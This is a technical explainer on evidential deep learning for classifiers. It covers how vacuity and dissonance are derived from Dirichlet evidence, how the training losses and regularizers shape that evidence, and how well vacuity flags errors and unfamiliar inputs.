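# Evidential deep learning and vacuity: can a model's own uncertainty flag its unreliable predictions?

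## What an evidential network outputs and how vacuity is computed

Evidential deep learning is a method for building neural-network classifiers that output both a prediction and a measure of how much evidence supports it. An ordinary classifier turns an input, such as a photograph, into a probability for each class. An evidential classifier outputs a non-negative amount of evidence for each class, and a short calculation converts these amounts into class probabilities and one extra number, the vacuity. Vacuity ranges from just above 0 to 1 and is high when the total evidence is small. Engineers use it to flag predictions that somebody should check before acting on them, which are those with vacuity above some threshold.

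Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir (2018) introduced the method in *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty*. Part of its appeal is that it takes less computation than the main alternatives, which involve training several networks and comparing their answers, or running one network many times with random variation. An evidential network needs only a single pass. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2024) make this advantage central to their case for the method in *A Comprehensive Survey on Evidential Deep Learning and Its Applications*.

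Users want vacuity both to measure missing evidence and to predict error, but missing evidence and error don't always occur together. A classifier with plenty of evidence will still be wrong about half the time on inputs that are truly ambiguous between two classes, and one with little evidence can guess right.

### What a list of probabilities leaves out

Most classifiers end in a softmax function, which converts the network's raw outputs z_k to probabilities, p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j). Adding the same constant to every raw output leaves the probabilities unchanged, so raw outputs of (1, 1, 1) and (10, 10, 10) both give each class a probability of one third. A high probability also doesn't guarantee that the network was trained on similar inputs. When Sensoy and colleagues rotated a handwritten 1 by 60 to 100 degrees, a standard network classified it as a 2 with high probability.

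A single probability does not show how much knowledge it is based on. Jøsang (2013), in *Subjective Logic*, compares a fair coin landing heads with life existing on some planet in a particular solar system. An observer might give both events a probability of 0.5, but the first figure is based on good knowledge of coins, while the second is chosen for lack of a better one.

Dempster–Shafer theory, developed by the statisticians Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer, represents ignorance by spreading a total of 1 over *sets* of possibilities. The amount on a set is its belief mass. Suppose an observer glimpses an animal at dusk and knows only that it is a cat, a dog or a fox. The observer might put 0.6 on {cat}, 0.1 on {dog} and the remaining 0.3 on {cat, dog, fox}. The 0.3 means "it is one of these, but I don't know which".

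Jøsang's subjective logic keeps the masses and adds a base rate for each class, which is its probability before any evidence. When a decision needs ordinary probabilities, each class's probability is its own mass plus its base rate times the uncommitted mass. With equal base rates of one third, the observer at dusk gets 0.7 for cat, 0.2 for dog and 0.1 for fox. Jøsang calls the combination of masses, uncommitted mass and base rates an *opinion*. Evidential networks use a restricted form that allows mass on single classes and on the full set, but not on a pair such as {cat, dog}. A network that can rule out fox but can't tell cat from dog therefore has to express this as evidence for cat and evidence for dog.

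### From evidence to vacuity

In subjective logic, every opinion with some uncommitted mass also corresponds to a Dirichlet distribution, which is a probability distribution over lists of class probabilities. For K classes it has K parameters, α_1 to α_K, and its density at a list (p_1, ..., p_K) is proportional to the product of the terms p_k^(α_k − 1). When every parameter is 1, all lists are equally likely. As the parameters grow, the distribution tightens around its mean.

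Sensoy and colleagues use the correspondence to go from a network's output to a vacuity score:

1. The network outputs evidence e_k ≥ 0 for each class. A final layer that cannot go below zero replaces the softmax.
2. The Dirichlet parameters are α_k = e_k + 1.
3. The Dirichlet strength is S = α_1 + ... + α_K, which equals the total evidence plus K.
4. The belief mass for each class is b_k = e_k / S.
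5. The vacuity is u = K / S.
6. The predicted probability of each class is the Dirichlet mean, α_k / S.

The masses and the vacuity sum to one, since the evidence adds up to S − K and (S − K)/S + K/S = 1. The predicted probability also equals b_k + u/K, which is the sharing rule from the dusk example with equal base rates. Eight years later, *Visualizing Uncertainty* (Jeong, Kaplan and colleagues, 2026), co-authored by Jøsang, restates the same chain of formulas.

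Sensoy and colleagues give a ten-class example. With no evidence, every α_k is 1, S is 10 and the vacuity is 1. If the network outputs 40 units of evidence for one class and none for the other nine, S is 50, the belief in that class is 40/50 = 0.8 and the vacuity is 10/50 = 0.2. The predicted probability of the class is 41/50 = 0.82.

The formulas for evidence come from counting. Someone who draws balls from an urn with K colours, initially treating all mixtures as equally likely, and sees e_k balls of each colour k ends up with exactly the Dirichlet distribution of step 2. *Generalized Evidential Deep Learning* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) accordingly interprets evidence as "pseudo-counts". However, the network computes evidence with a function learned in training rather than by counting, and nothing in steps 1 to 6 makes 40 units of evidence correspond to 40 training images, or to any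 fixed number of them. Whether the amount of evidence tracks the data at all depends on the training loss.

The number K in the formula for vacuity is a convention too. In the general form, α_k = e_k + a_k W and u = W/S, where a_k is the base rate and W is a prior weight that sets how much evidence is needed to change the opinion. Choosing W = K makes the no-evidence state uniform over all lists of probabilities. Jøsang objected to this choice for problems with many classes, years before anyone applied it to neural networks. With 100 classes and W = 100, an outcome observed a hundred times, with no other outcome observed, gets a probability of only about one half. The choice also makes vacuity depend on the number of classes. Reducing vacuity to 0.1 takes nine units of evidence per class, which is 27 units for three classes and 9,000 for a thousand. A vacuity of 0.3 represents a hundred times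 as much evidence on a thousand-class problem as on a ten-class problem, so a threshold that suits one may not suit the other.

The formula also has some support from outside subjective logic. A common Bayesian measure of uncertainty about the class probabilities is mutual information, roughly how much an observer would expect to learn about those probabilities from seeing the true label. Liu and colleagues show that for a Dirichlet distribution with large S, mutual information is approximately (K − 1)/(2S), so it shrinks in proportion to 1/S, as vacuity does. If the Dirichlet distribution fairly represents what the network has learned, vacuity is therefore a reasonable summary of the uncertainty about the class probabilities.

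### The same vacuity, different answers

Three outputs of a three-class network show what vacuity registers and what it ignores.

With evidence (0, 0, 0), S is 3, the vacuity is 1 and each class has probability 0.33. With evidence (27, 0, 0), S is 30, the vacuity is 0.1 and the leading class has probability 28/30, or 0.93, which is nearly certain. With evidence (14, 13, 0), S is still 30 and the vacuity is still 0.1, but the two leading classes have probabilities 0.50 and 0.47, which is close to a coin toss. The vacuity is the same in the last two cases because it depends only on the total evidence, which is 27 in each.

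Jøsang, Cho and Chen (2018), in *Uncertainty Characteristics of Subjective Opinions*, define a companion score for the coin-toss case, dissonance, which is high when strong evidence supports competing classes. It starts from the balance between two belief masses:

Bal(b_j, b_k) = 1 − |b_j − b_k| / (b_j + b_k)

The balance is 1 when the masses are equal and 0 when one of them is zero. Dissonance then takes each class in turn, averages its balance against the other classes (weighting each by its own mass), and adds up the results in proportion to the class's mass:

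diss = Σ_k b_k × [ Σ_j b_j Bal(b_j, b_k) / Σ_j b_j ], where j runs over the classes other than k.

For evidence (14, 13, 0), the masses are 0.467, 0.433 and 0. The balance between the first two is 1 − 0.033/0.9 = 0.963. Because the third mass is 0, only this balance contributes to the dissonance, which is (0.467 + 0.433) × 0.963, or about 0.87.

For evidence (27, 0, 0), the dissonance is 0, but the formula doesn't give this value directly. The leading class's competitors have no mass, so the fraction in brackets becomes zero over zero. Jøsang and colleagues set all such fractions to 1, which here would give a dissonance of 0.9 even though the evidence is unanimous. Letting the competitors' masses approach zero gives 0, the only value that fits the idea of conflict. For the empty output (0, 0, 0), *Uncertainty Aware Semi-Supervised Learning on Graph Data* (2020) sets dissonance to 0.

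The standard alternative to vacuity is predictive entropy, H = −Σ_k p_k ln p_k, which measures how spread out the predicted probabilities are. It can be computed from any softmax classifier's output, without evidence. For three classes it ranges from 0 to ln 3, about 1.10. Entropy easily separates evidence of (27, 0, 0) from evidence of (14, 13, 0), but it can't distinguish evidence spread equally across classes from no evidence. In an example from *Multidimensional Uncertainty-Aware Evidential Neural Networks* (2020), Dirichlet parameters of (50, 50, 50), meaning 49 units of evidence for every class, have the same entropy as (1, 1, 1), meaning none.

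| Evidence | S | Vacuity | Predicted probabilities | Entropy | Dissonance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | 3 | 1.00 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1.10 | 0 |
| (27, 0, 0) | 30 | 0.10 | 0.93, 0.03, 0.03 | 0.29 | 0 |
| (14, 13, 0) | 30 | 0.10 | 0.50, 0.47, 0.03 | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| (49, 49, 49) | 150 | 0.02 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1.10 | 0.98 |

Shi, Zhao and colleagues (2020) prove this pattern as a theorem in *Multifaceted Uncertainty Estimation for Label-Efficient Deep Learning*. Entropy reaches its maximum either when there is no evidence or, in the limit, when unlimited evidence is divided equally among the classes. Both conditions cannot hold at once, because dissonance cannot exceed 1 − u. They wanted to choose which unlabelled examples to send to human annotators, and an input with no evidence calls for a different response from one on a class boundary where evidence is plentiful.

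Vacuity sets a minimum on the chance of error implied by the network's output. For a given S, this chance is lowest when all the evidence is on one class, which leaves each of the others with probability 1/S. The probability that the top class is wrong is then (K − 1)/S, which equals u(K − 1)/K. With three classes and a vacuity of 0.1, the implied chance of error ranges from 0.07, for evidence (27, 0, 0), to 0.67, for evidence (9, 9, 9). High vacuity therefore rules out a probability near 1 for any class, but low vacuity is compatible with both confident and evenly spread probabilities. The actual error rate may differ from the implied one.

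### Two kinds of uncertainty, and two kinds of input

The literature usually explains the contrast between missing and conflicting evidence with two older terms, epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge and should shrink with more data, while aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the data, and more data does not remove it. *Evaluating Robustness of Predictive Uncertainty Estimation* (Kopetzki, Charpentier and colleagues, 2020) illustrates aleatoric uncertainty with a fair coin, for which the right prediction is 0.5 however many tosses one has watched, and epistemic uncertainty with an image of an unknown object. *JUCAL* (2026) describes aleatoric uncertainty as the doubt that would remain for someone who knew the true probability of every label for a particular input.

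The unknown object is an out-of-distribution (OOD) input, meaning it comes from a different source than the training data. In-distribution (ID) inputs come from the same source as the training data. For a network trained to read handwritten digits, a new handwritten 7 is ID and a photograph of a cat is OOD.

Sensoy and colleagues present u = K/S as the epistemic uncertainty of a classification, and later work has kept this interpretation. For evidential networks, the software library described in *probly* (2026) computes vacuity as the epistemic score and predictive entropy as the total uncertainty. Dissonance has no equally settled interpretation. Gao and colleagues regard it as a mixture of epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty.

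The terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" are popular, but their meanings are not settled. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues that researchers use them for too many different ideas and should start from the decision at stake instead. Even Jøsang and colleagues, who created the formalism, use the terms differently. They classify doubt over whether a die is loaded as aleatory, but add that enough throws will reduce it, which would make it epistemic under the definitions above.

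*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves that epistemic uncertainty cannot be defined as uncertainty "reducible by more training data". In its counterexample, a hidden fair coin fixes the label of every type-1 input, while all the training data are of type 0 and have unrelated random labels. The uncertainty about a type-1 input is pure ignorance, because anyone who knew the result of the coin flip would have none. No amount of type-0 data reduces this uncertainty, but a single type-1 example removes it. The cat photograph is a similar case, since a million more handwritten digits would teach the network nothing about cats. More data should be expected to reduce ignorance only if it includes the relevant kind of input, so a score that falls as the training set grows does not necessarily measure ignorance about unfamiliar inputs.

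### How researchers grade an uncertainty score

An uncertainty score is useful when it is higher for unreliable predictions than for reliable ones. To illustrate the usual measures of this, suppose five test images have vacuities of 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.40 and 0.70, and the classifier is wrong on the images at 0.20 and 0.70.

Selective prediction means answering only when the score is below a threshold and passing the other inputs to a person or a fallback system. Coverage is the share of inputs answered, and selective risk is the error rate among them. With a threshold of 0.3, the system answers three of the five images and gets one wrong, so coverage is 60% and selective risk is 33%. If it answered all five, the risk would be 40%. Lowering the threshold to 0.15 reduces the risk to zero and coverage to 40%.

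The area under the risk–coverage curve (AURC) does not depend on a choice of threshold. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) computes it by accepting predictions one at a time, from least to most uncertain, recording the error rate after each, and averaging these rates. The five images give error rates of 0, 0, 1/3, 1/4 and 2/5, for an AURC of about 0.20. Lower is better. A perfect ordering, with both mistakes at the end, would score 0.13, and a random ordering would score 0.40 on average, which is the overall error rate. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) interprets AURC as an estimate of the risk a user would face if someone picked the coverage at random.

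AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen bad case has a higher score than a randomly chosen good one. Random scores give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1. The five images contain two mistakes and three correct answers, which makes six pairs of one mistake and one correct answer. The mistake at 0.70 scores higher than all three correct answers, and the mistake at 0.20 scores higher than two of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

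AUROC and AURC can disagree when comparing methods, because AURC rewards accuracy as well as ranking. For example, a second classifier might have the same five vacuities but be wrong only on the image at 0.20. Its AUROC is 0.5, so its vacuity ranks mistakes no better than chance. Its AURC is still 0.16, better than the first classifier's 0.20, because it makes fewer mistakes. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) reports AURC relative to a random ordering, which accounts for the baseline. Kopetzki and colleagues use the area under the precision–recall curve, because the numbers of correct and incorrect predictions are far from equal.

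### Three jobs for one number

A high AUROC means little unless we know what counted as a bad case. Researchers have used vacuity to detect misclassified inputs, unfamiliar inputs and adversarial inputs, and Kopetzki and colleagues test these separately in their study of the wider family of networks that output Dirichlet distributions.

Vacuity can be used to flag a classifier's mistakes on test data from the same source as the training data. This use matters most for everyday selective prediction, but the vacuity formula gives the least reason to expect success at it. If most mistakes come from ambiguity, such as a sloppy 4 that could pass for a 9, a well-trained network should output plenty of evidence for both digits, so its vacuity will be low and its entropy high. Vacuity can help where mistakes cluster on rare variants that the training data barely covered, such as a 7 with an unusual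 crossbar. Which kind of mistake dominates depends on the dataset.

*Flagging unfamiliar inputs.* The good cases are now ID inputs and the bad cases are OOD ones. If the cat photograph has the higher vacuity in 90 out of 100 random pairings of a cat with a digit, the AUROC is about 0.9. This figure doesn't depend on whether the network reads the digits correctly, so it isn't evidence that vacuity finds misread digits. Vacuity is a natural score for this task because it measures missing evidence, whereas entropy may be similar for an ambiguous digit and a cat. But vacuity flags unfamiliar inputs only if the network outputs little evidence for inputs unlike its training data. The formula converts low evidence into high vacuity but doesn't ensure that the evidence is low for those inputs.

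*Flagging adversarial inputs.* An adversarial input is one that somebody has altered slightly to change the predicted class, such as a photograph of a frog that the network classifies as a deer after changes too faint for a person to notice. One way to test vacuity is to check whether it is higher for altered images than for clean ones. Kopetzki and colleagues doubt that this is the right goal. A person would still see a frog, so they think the best classifier would still answer "frog", and a rise in uncertainty is second best. Adversarial inputs also differ from blurred digits or stray cat photographs because an attacker who knows how a system computes vacuity can search for alterations that change the class and keep the evidence high.

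## How a network is trained to produce evidence

Each training image is labeled with its class but not with an amount of evidence, so the network has no target amount to match. The amounts it learns to produce depend on the training loss, a number computed from each output and the true class that is lower for better outputs. Training repeatedly adjusts the network's weights to reduce the average loss. It tends to raise the evidence for a class if more evidence would reduce the loss on an image, and to lower it if less evidence would.

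### From raw outputs to evidence

Evidence cannot be negative, so the last layer needs a function that makes the network's raw outputs non-negative. Sensoy and colleagues used ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero. Other evidential networks use softplus or the exponential function.

| Function | Evidence for raw output z | z = −5 | z = 0 | z = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | max(0, z) | 0 | 0 | 3 |
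| Softplus | log(1 + exp(z)) | 0.007 | 0.69 | 3.05 |
| Exponential | exp(z) | 0.007 | 1 | 20.1 |

Only ReLU can output exactly zero evidence. The exponential grows so fast that a raw output of 7 gives more than a thousand units of evidence. For a three-class network, raw outputs of (3, −5, −5) give a vacuity of 0.50 with ReLU and 0.13 with the exponential. Training can compensate by shifting the raw outputs, but later experiments showed that the choice of function also affects how well the network learns.

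### Three losses for a Dirichlet output

Let c be the true class of an image, let y_k be 1 for that class and 0 for the others, and let p_k = α_k / S be the predicted probability of class k. Sensoy and colleagues derive three losses from the predicted Dirichlet distribution.

*Type II maximum likelihood* averages the true class's probability over the whole Dirichlet distribution, which gives α_c / S, and takes the negative logarithm:

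L = log S − log α_c

*Expected cross-entropy* takes the logarithm before averaging. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for softmax classifiers, is the negative logarithm of the true class's probability. Averaging it over all the lists of probabilities that the Dirichlet distribution allows gives

L = ψ(S) − ψ(α_c)

where ψ is the digamma function, the derivative of the logarithm of the gamma function (which extends the factorial to fractions). For whole numbers the difference is a simple sum: 1/α_c + 1/(α_c + 1) + ... + 1/(S − 1).

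*Expected squared error* averages the squared distance between the label and the list of probabilities. It splits into two parts:

L = Σ_k (y_k − p_k)² + Σ_k p_k (1 − p_k) / (S + 1)

The first sum is an error term, which depends only on the predicted probabilities. The second is the variance of the Dirichlet distribution, which shrinks as total evidence grows.

Sensoy and colleagues chose the squared-error loss because, in their experiments, the other two produced excessively high belief masses and less stable results. They left explaining this to future work. They proved that the error term falls when the network adds evidence for the true class or removes evidence from the wrong class with the most evidence. For each class, the error term is always larger than the variance term, which they interpret as prioritizing fit to the labels over reducing variance.

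### The penalty on misleading evidence

These losses can leave considerable evidence on wrong classes. Sensoy and colleagues give the example of a network that learns to produce evidence for the digit 0 when an image contains a large circle. Some 6s contain the same circle. If such 6s are rare, weakening the response to circles would raise the loss on many 0s and lower it on only a few 6s, so the network keeps producing evidence for 0 on those 6s. This does little harm as long as the evidence for 6 is larger. But when the network cannot classify an image correctly, Sensoy and colleagues want the total evidence to shrink to zero.

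To achieve this they add a KL regularizer. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and it is zero when the two are the same. Here it compares the predicted Dirichlet distribution with the uniform one, in which every parameter is 1 and the vacuity is 1. Applied directly, the penalty would also discourage evidence for the true class. The calculation therefore starts by resetting the true class's parameter to 1 and leaving the others as they are. With α̃_k for the parameters after this change and S̃ for their sum, the penalty is

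KL = log [ Γ(S̃) / (Γ(K) Π_k Γ(α̃_k)) ] + Σ_k (α̃_k − 1) [ψ(α̃_k) − ψ(S̃)]

where Γ is the gamma function. The full training loss is L + λ_t × KL. The weight λ_t is min(1, t/10), where t counts epochs, or passes through the training data, so the penalty reaches full strength at the tenth. Early in training the network misclassifies many images that it will later get right, and a full penalty from the start could drive their evidence to zero before the network had learned to recognize them.

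### A confidently wrong prediction

Suppose a three-class network outputs evidence (8, 0, 0) for an image whose true class is 2. The Dirichlet parameters are (9, 1, 1) and their sum S is 11, so the network gives class 1 a probability of 0.82. The error term is (81 + 100 + 1)/121 = 1.504 and the variance term is 0.026, for a squared-error loss of 1.53. With no evidence, the two terms would be 0.667 and 0.167, for a loss of 0.83.

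The KL penalty widens the gap. Class 2 has no evidence to remove, so the parameters stay at (9, 1, 1) and the penalty is log 45 − 8(1/9 + 1/10), or 2.12, compared with 0 when there is no evidence. The table also includes the other two losses and the case in which the network assigns its eight units of evidence to the correct class.

| Evidence (true class 2) | Vacuity | Squared error | Type II likelihood | Expected cross-entropy | KL penalty |
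|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (8, 0, 0) | 0.27 | 1.53 | 2.40 | 2.93 | 2.12 |
| (0, 0, 0) | 1.00 | 0.83 | 1.10 | 1.50 | 0 |
| (0, 8, 0) | 0.27 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0 |

All three losses are lower for an "I do not know" output than for a confident mistake. With the squared-error loss, the difference is 0.70 without the KL penalty and 2.81 with the penalty at full weight. This design is a reason to expect vacuity to flag errors, because when the network cannot classify an image correctly, training favours an output with little evidence and therefore high vacuity.

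The last row of the table shows, however, that evidence for the correct class lowers the loss much further than withdrawing all evidence does, so training pushes the network towards zero evidence only on images it cannot fit. A network large enough to memorize its training set has few such images left by the end of training. The loss also acts only on training images, so a misclassified new image will have high vacuity only if the low evidence learned on difficult training images carries over to it.

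The KL regularizer also affects vacuity on ambiguous images. By definition, vacuity should be low for the sloppy 4 that could pass for a 9. But whichever label such an image has, the penalty counts the evidence for the other digit as misleading. Take the output (14, 13, 0), and suppose the true class is equally likely to be either of the first two. The squared-error loss then averages 0.52 and the KL penalty 2.92, for a total of 3.44, compared with 0.83 for an output with no evidence. At full weight, the penalty therefore lowers the evidence on ambiguous images too, so vacuity rises where the classes conflict as well as where evidence is missing. As a result, vacuity should predict error better but be less reliable as a measure of missing evidence.

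### Where learning stops

An output of zero evidence has a side effect that Pandey and Yu (2023), in *Learn to Accumulate Evidence from All Training Samples*, trace to the gradient. The gradient is the rate at which the loss changes when a weight or a raw output changes, and each training step moves the weights in proportion to it. For the type II likelihood loss, the gradient with respect to the raw output z_k is

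(1/S − y_k/α_k) × (slope of the evidence function at z_k)

With three classes and no evidence, the bracketed term for the true class is 1/3 − 1 = −2/3. A softmax classifier that gives the true class a probability of one third has this same gradient, and it learns quickly from the image. In the evidential network, however, this term is multiplied by the slope of ReLU, which is zero for every negative raw output. The product is then zero, so the image has no effect on the weights even though it is labelled.

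Pandey and Yu prove that the gradient vanishes at zero evidence for all three losses and all three evidence functions. With softplus and the exponential this happens only in the limit, because their evidence never reaches zero, but learning becomes very slow well before that. At a raw output of −5, both functions have a slope of about 0.007. The KL regularizer can't restart learning, because it never acts on the true class and its gradient is zero when the wrong classes have no evidence. It can make the problem worse by pushing more images towards zero evidence.

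Pandey and Yu showed the effect with only four images of handwritten digits. They trained a small network on the images using ReLU and the squared-error loss, without the KL regularizer. The network learned two of the digits. Evidence for the other two fell to zero within a few steps and stayed there, so accuracy on the training images was still 50% after 100 steps. The same network with a softmax output learned all four.

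On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, they counted the training images with an average of at most 0.01 units of evidence per class, which means a vacuity of at least 0.99. After 200 epochs with the type II likelihood loss and the KL regularizer at full weight, the count was 29,483 out of 50,000 with softplus, 48,318 with the exponential and all 50,000 with ReLU. This high vacuity came from the way the loss and the evidence function worked together. It can't have come from a lack of similar training data, because the networks had processed every one of these images 200 times.

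Pandey and Yu recommend the exponential, partly because its slope is 1 + exp(z) times softplus's. For negative raw outputs this factor is less than 2, and the counts above favour softplus. The exponential has a clearer advantage when the network outputs a large amount of evidence for a wrong class. With the type II likelihood loss and ReLU or softplus, the gradient that should reduce this evidence is about 1/S, so it shrinks as the evidence grows. With the exponential, the gradient is e_k/S, which stays close to the softmax gradient.

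Pandey and Yu's results also reverse the original preference for squared error. Sensoy and colleagues had worked with ten handwritten digits and five classes of photographs. On the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, with a much weaker KL regularizer, the exponential network reached 43% accuracy with squared error and 76% with either of the other losses. The softplus network reached 16% and 74%. Pandey and Yu attribute this to the squared-error loss never exceeding 2, however bad the mistake, which limits how strongly any one image can correct the network.

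### Restoring the gradient

*Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models* (Pandey, Choi and Yu, 2025) addresses this problem by adding a loss term that raises the evidence for the true class. The term equals −u × z_c when the true class's raw output z_c is negative, and 0 otherwise, where u is the vacuity. Each training step treats u as a constant, so when z_c is negative, the term's gradient with respect to z_c is −u. At zero evidence this gradient is −1, which pushes the network strongly towards the correct class. The term works where the other losses fail because it acts directly on the raw output, so its gradient doesn't depend on the slope of the evidence function. As evidence accumulates, u falls and the term weakens.

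The same paper introduces an evidence function that equals exp(z) when the raw output z is negative and z + 1 when it is positive. The function keeps the exponential's slope where evidence is close to zero, but evidence grows only linearly for positive outputs.

In ordinary classification, the extra term raised accuracy by only 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, a larger set of photographs, when the network used something other than ReLU. Replacing ReLU had a much larger effect. ReLU networks reached only 56% on CIFAR-100 and 33% on Tiny-ImageNet, while the alternatives reached about 76% and 90% even without the extra term.

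The gains from the extra term were much larger where zero evidence was a serious problem. When Pandey and colleagues adapted a pretrained network to CIFAR-100 with only five labelled images per class, the term raised the accuracy of the exponential version from 49% to 77%. In ordinary CIFAR-100 training with the KL regularizer at full weight, it raised accuracy from 34% to about 70%.

The 70% network was still badly underconfident, with an expected calibration error (the average gap between predicted confidence and actual accuracy) of 26.4%. The 34% network's error was 1.6%, but only because it gave nearly uniform probabilities on many images and was usually wrong. So the extra term restored learning but did not make the amount of evidence match the network's reliability.

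The extra term also works against the KL regularizer, which Sensoy and colleagues intended to shrink evidence to zero on images that the network cannot classify. The extra term is strongest on exactly those images. When Pandey and colleagues trained on CIFAR-100 without the regularizer, however, vacuity was low for all the test images, whether or not the network classified them correctly. An engineer therefore has to choose a weight for the regularizer that separates the vacuities of reliable and unreliable predictions while still letting the network learn.

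### Changing the prior weight and dropping the variance

In *R-EDL* ("relaxed" evidential deep learning), Chen, Gao and Xu (2024) question two other parts of the original method: the 1 added to each amount of evidence and the variance term in the loss.

The added 1 comes from setting the prior weight W equal to the number of classes, a choice that Jøsang had already criticized for problems with many classes. R-EDL instead uses α_k = e_k + λ, where λ = W/K is adjustable. (This λ is not the weight on the KL regularizer.) In Jøsang's example, where one of 100 classes is observed a hundred times and the others never, λ = 0.1 raises the observed class's probability from about one half to 100.1/110, or 0.91.

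Chen and colleagues still compute vacuity as K/S. The general formula of subjective logic is W/S, which here equals λK/S. The two versions rank inputs identically, but K/S can exceed 1 when λ is below 1. With no evidence and λ = 0.1, K/S is 10.

R-EDL keeps the error term and the KL regularizer but drops the variance term, because the variance term can always be reduced by adding evidence and reaches zero only when evidence is infinite. In the misclassified example, the variance term is 0.026 for eight units of wrong evidence and 0.167 for no evidence, so this term alone would favour the confident mistake. The loss as a whole favours zero evidence only because the error term outweighs the variance term.

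On CIFAR-10, a ten-class set of photographs, the original method reached 83.6% accuracy and R-EDL 90.1%. Dropping only the variance term gave 88.5%, and changing only λ gave 90.0%, so either change alone produced most of the improvement. Chen and colleagues chose λ = 0.1 because it gave the best accuracy on held-out data. Accuracy stayed near 90% for values from 0.06 to 0.5 and fell to 86.4% at 1.5. In other experiments they chose values up to 0.8. How much evidence counts as "a little" therefore depends partly on tuning, and they tuned for accuracy rather than for the quality of the vacuity score.

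### How much the Dirichlet losses add

Dropping the variance term leaves the ordinary squared error between the label and the mean probabilities. In *Plug-in Losses for Evidential Deep Learning*, Hayta, Laus and colleagues (2026) show that this kind of simplification works more generally. A plug-in loss applies an ordinary loss to the mean of the Dirichlet distribution, α_k / S, instead of averaging the loss over the distribution. They prove that for smooth losses, the difference between the plug-in loss and the averaged loss shrinks at least as fast as 1/(S + 1).

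The proof expands the loss around the mean. The first correction is proportional to the average deviation from the mean, which is zero by definition. The second depends on the variances and covariances of the Dirichlet distribution, which all contain the factor 1/(S + 1). The remaining terms are of the same order or smaller. For squared error, the variance term is the entire correction.

Cross-entropy needs a separate proof because it grows without limit as the true class's probability approaches zero. Hayta and colleagues show that the difference between the expected and plug-in versions shrinks in proportion to 1/S as long as this probability stays above a fixed minimum. For evidence (27, 0, 0) and true class 1, the expected cross-entropy is 0.070 and the plug-in version is 0.069. For evidence (8, 0, 0) and true class 2, which is a misclassification, the values are 2.93 and 2.40. The approximation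 is therefore good for well-supported correct predictions and poor for a confident mistake with moderate evidence.

Type II maximum likelihood, one of the three original losses, needs no approximation. The loss, log S − log α_c, equals −log(α_c / S), which is ordinary cross-entropy applied to the mean probabilities.

If the evidence is e_k = exp(z_k) and the Dirichlet parameters are α_k = e_k, without the added 1, the mean probabilities are exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j), which is the softmax function. Hayta and colleagues therefore treat the standard softmax classifier as a special case of a simplified evidential classifier. One can still compute K/S for it, but the result is no longer a share of belief and can exceed 1.

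In the special case, an ordinary loss does not determine the total evidence. Adding 2 to every raw output of a softmax classifier multiplies all the evidence by about 7.4 and divides K/S by the same number, but leaves the probabilities and the loss unchanged. Adding 1 to each class's evidence makes the probabilities depend on the total when evidence is scarce, but has less effect when it is plentiful. For example, evidence of (90, 10, 0) gives the leading class a probability of 0.88, and evidence of (900, 100, 0) gives it 0.90, although the vacuity is about ten times lower in the second case.

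Vacuity's information must therefore come from something other than averaging over a Dirichlet distribution. One source is the 1 added to each class's evidence, which makes high probabilities require a lot of evidence. A three-class network needs at least 197 units of evidence to give one class a probability of 0.99, so fitting the labels raises the total evidence on images that the network classifies confidently. Another source is the KL regularizer, which lowers evidence where the network would otherwise support wrong classes. In Hayta and colleagues' speech-recognition experiment, adding this regularizer to a softmax classifier greatly improved selective prediction by vacuity and changed the results for entropy much less.

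A regularizer that works perfectly, however, leaves vacuity with no information about errors beyond what the predicted probabilities contain. It removes all evidence except that for the leading class, so the probability of that class is 1 − u(K − 1)/K. Vacuity, the top probability and predictive entropy then rank inputs in the same order of uncertainty. Vacuity adds information only if the network spreads different amounts of evidence over several classes and those amounts track the reliability of its predictions.

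Every loss term applies only to labelled training images, so the losses don't directly constrain the network's output on unfamiliar inputs. A digit classifier trained this way is never penalized for outputting 40 units of evidence on a photograph of a cat. Its vacuity on the photograph depends on how the function it learned from digits happens to extend to cats.

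## The case for vacuity as a warning sign

The training losses do not determine how much evidence a digit classifier will output for a photograph of a cat, so the case for vacuity depends largely on experiments. Proponents also argue that vacuity takes little computation and conveys information that a list of probabilities cannot.

### One pass through one network

An evidential network produces its prediction and its vacuity in a single pass, while the main alternatives need several passes for each input. A deep ensemble consists of separately trained networks, often five, and Monte Carlo dropout runs one network many times with different random parts switched off. If one pass takes 20 milliseconds, five networks running in turn take 100 milliseconds per image and need five times the memory for their weights.

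Gao and colleagues argue that the computation required by the mainstream methods has kept them out of much industrial use, and that safety-critical applications such as driving and medical diagnosis need a method that requires less. Engineers can also easily convert an existing classifier to an evidential one, often by changing only the output layer and the loss.

These savings are relative to ensembles and repeated passes. Predictive entropy from an ordinary softmax classifier also takes a single pass, so computation is no reason to prefer vacuity to entropy. Gao and colleagues acknowledge the common criticism that evidential networks estimate uncertainty less well than mainstream methods. They suggest combining evidential networks with deep ensembles, which would lose most of the savings in computation.

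### An explicit "I do not know"

Sensoy and colleagues ask whether a network trained on handwritten digits could output "I do not know" for a picture of a cat. A softmax classifier can't, because equal class probabilities may also mean that the input is ambiguous. For an evidential network, Sensoy and colleagues treat a vacuity of 1 as "I do not know". They warn that their accuracy figures may be misleading because they count these outputs as mistakes.

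A separate number for ignorance is also useful when a system combines several sources. Gao and colleagues describe Trusted Multi-view Classification, in which each source produces its own belief masses and vacuity, and a rule from Dempster–Shafer theory merges them. Suppose a camera's network assigns a belief of 0.8 to "car", out of three classes, and has a vacuity of 0.2, while a laser scanner's network outputs no evidence because of fog. The rule leaves the camera's belief and vacuity unchanged. Averaging the two sets of probabilities would instead cut the probability of a car from 0.87 to 0.60. The advantage disappears if the scanner's network outputs plenty of evidence in fog.

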